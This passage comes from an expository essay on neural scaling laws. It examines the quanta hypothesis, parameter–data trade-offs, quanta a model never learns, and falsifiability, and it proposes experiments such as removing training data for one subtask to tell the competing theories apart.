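These results don't refute the quanta hypothesis, which claims that power-law frequencies produce a power-law loss but doesn't claim they are the only possible cause. However, the results weaken any argument that infers power-law frequencies from a power-law loss. Barkeshli and colleagues caution that the exponents depended on which part of each curve they fitted, and that the results on random graphs required a careful search for good training settings.

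### Trading parameters for data

The original quanta theory treats parameters and data as separate bottlenecks, so doubling the parameters does not reduce the loss when data are the limit. In real models, more of one can make up for less of the other. The Chinchilla formula, as refitted by Barkeshli and colleagues, gives the same loss for one billion parameters with 20 billion tokens as for two billion parameters with about 12 billion tokens. The quanta theory could accommodate this if larger networks needed fewer examples to learn each quantum. At this point on the curve, doubling the network's size would have to reduce the number of examples needed by about 40%. That is conceivable, but the theory does not explain why it would happen.

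The joint formula that Xu and colleagues tested allows such trades because it adds the two limits instead of taking the stricter one. Its good fit is not specific evidence for quanta, because Kaplan and colleagues had already used a formula of very similar shape in 2020 without assuming discrete skills. Barkeshli and colleagues trace that earlier formula to an assumption about how the loss behaves with very large amounts of data.

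A constant data exponent may be too simple. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model size in the Chinchilla data, the squared error was about a sixth of the single formula's, as one would expect with so many more constants. A small neural network that predicted the loss from model size and data had a little over half the formula's error on held-out runs. A theory of scaling therefore has to explain how model size and data interact, as well as match the two exponents.

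### Quanta that never arrive

A loss curve also can't show whether a model is learning all the quanta. Suppose a type of network can never learn every Mth quantum in the order of usefulness, perhaps because its architecture can't carry out the necessary computation. The missing quanta have ranks M, 2M, 3M and so on, and their combined frequency is

p_M + p_2M + p_3M + … = M^(−(α+1)).

These predictions always keep their high loss, which adds a constant to the curve. The remaining quanta are slightly sparser along the list, but their frequencies still fall with the same exponent. After n quanta, the loss is

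L_n ≈ a + (b − a) · M^(−(α+1)) + constant · n^(−α).

For M = 10 and α = 0.34, the missing tenth of the quanta raises the loss by about 4.6% of the original gap between a and b. Someone fitting the curve would find the usual exponent and count this increase as irreducible loss. The model could improve exactly as the scaling law predicts and never acquire certain skills, however large it became.

Two-layer transformers may be a real example of missing quanta, which one would expect to raise the irreducible loss but leave the exponent almost unchanged. Barkeshli and colleagues trained such networks with 100 tokens of context and found a parameter exponent of 0.365 in the Chinchilla formula, compared with 0.347 for the much deeper Chinchilla models. The irreducible loss was 2.80, compared with 1.82. The shallow networks surely lack many of the deeper models' skills, which could explain the higher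 loss, but the training text and context length also differed, so the comparison is only an illustration.

Researchers would have to look at individual predictions to detect missing quanta. If people or another type of network can predict some tokens that no model in a family learns to predict at any size, part of that family's apparent irreducible loss comes from a missing skill.

### Could an experiment prove the hypothesis wrong?

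In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish two claims about scaling. The first, that errors fall as a power of the computation used, is falsifiable because it predicts numbers. They argue that the second, that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as models scale, is unfalsifiable because it doesn't predict which abilities will emerge or when.

The quanta hypothesis goes further than the second claim because it also predicts that models learn the most useful skills first. With a list of quanta and their frequencies, one could therefore predict what a model will learn next. Without the list, one can explain away every failed prediction by supposing that the token is polygenic, the skill is unusually complex, or the clusters are not the quanta.

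Michaud admits in his 2026 essay that no clean experiment could yet falsify the hypothesis. It has survived so far partly because nobody knows how to test its central claim on text. The hypothesis is still meaningful, since better methods for finding quanta would remove some of the excuses for failed predictions.

### Observations that would tell the theories apart

The theories differ most in what they imply for single predictions. The table lists what one would expect for a subtask with plenty of training examples. Some entries are inferences, because most of these theories describe only averages.

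| Theory | Loss on one token as training continues | Losses on that token across seeds | After removing most of the subtask's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta | Flat, then a short drop | Two groups if only some runs have learned the skill | No change until too few examples remain, then failure |
| Smooth function on a manifold | Gradual decline | One group | Gradually worse, with some effect on similar text |
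| Kernel modes | Fastest decline at the start | One group, with little variation | Gradually worse wherever the kernel sees similarity |
| Strong superposition | No clear prediction | One group, spread out by chance overlaps | Worse on the subtask, slightly better on features that overlapped with it |
| Growing horizon | No prediction for single tokens | No prediction | Little change overall if correlations over distance stay the same |

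Loss curves for individual tokens are the easiest evidence to collect, but they mainly help distinguish quanta from the kernel theory, under which there are no plateaus. They are less useful for distinguishing quanta from gradual approximation, because a smooth function can also change quickly in one region. Comparing runs with different random seeds works better for this, but only near the point where some runs have learned a skill and others have not.

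Removing data for one subtask would probably be the most decisive experiment, because it can reveal a threshold. Researchers would choose a subtask with a clear boundary, such as ending lines in fixed-width text, and train models on the same corpus with different shares of that text removed. They would replace it with other text to keep the amount of training constant.

Suppose the full corpus contains 100,000 examples of the subtask and a model needs 1,000 to learn it. Removing 90% would leave the loss on those newlines unchanged, while removing 99.5% would raise it to where it was before the model learned the subtask. If the model instead approximates a smooth function, with a data exponent of 0.28 for this subtask, removing 90% would raise the reducible loss on it by about 90%. Training with several seeds at each level would show whether runs near the threshold split into two groups or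 all get somewhat worse.

If removing the training text for a subtask harms only that subtask, the data probably consist of separate clusters, whether or not the model learns each of them suddenly. If the harm extends to related text, such as code with wrapped comments or poems with regular lines, and fades gradually, a manifold is the better description. A shared prerequisite could make these cases hard to tell apart, because removing the text that teaches a model to count characters would also harm every other skill that uses the count.

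To test the horizon theory, researchers could instead cut the training documents into passages of 32 tokens and shuffle them. This would remove long-range correlations but leave most words, phrases and short facts as common as before. If a growing horizon drives progress, the loss should level off once the model makes full use of 32 tokens. The loss should keep falling as a power law if progress comes from learning a long tail of rare skills, provided enough of those skills need only a short context.
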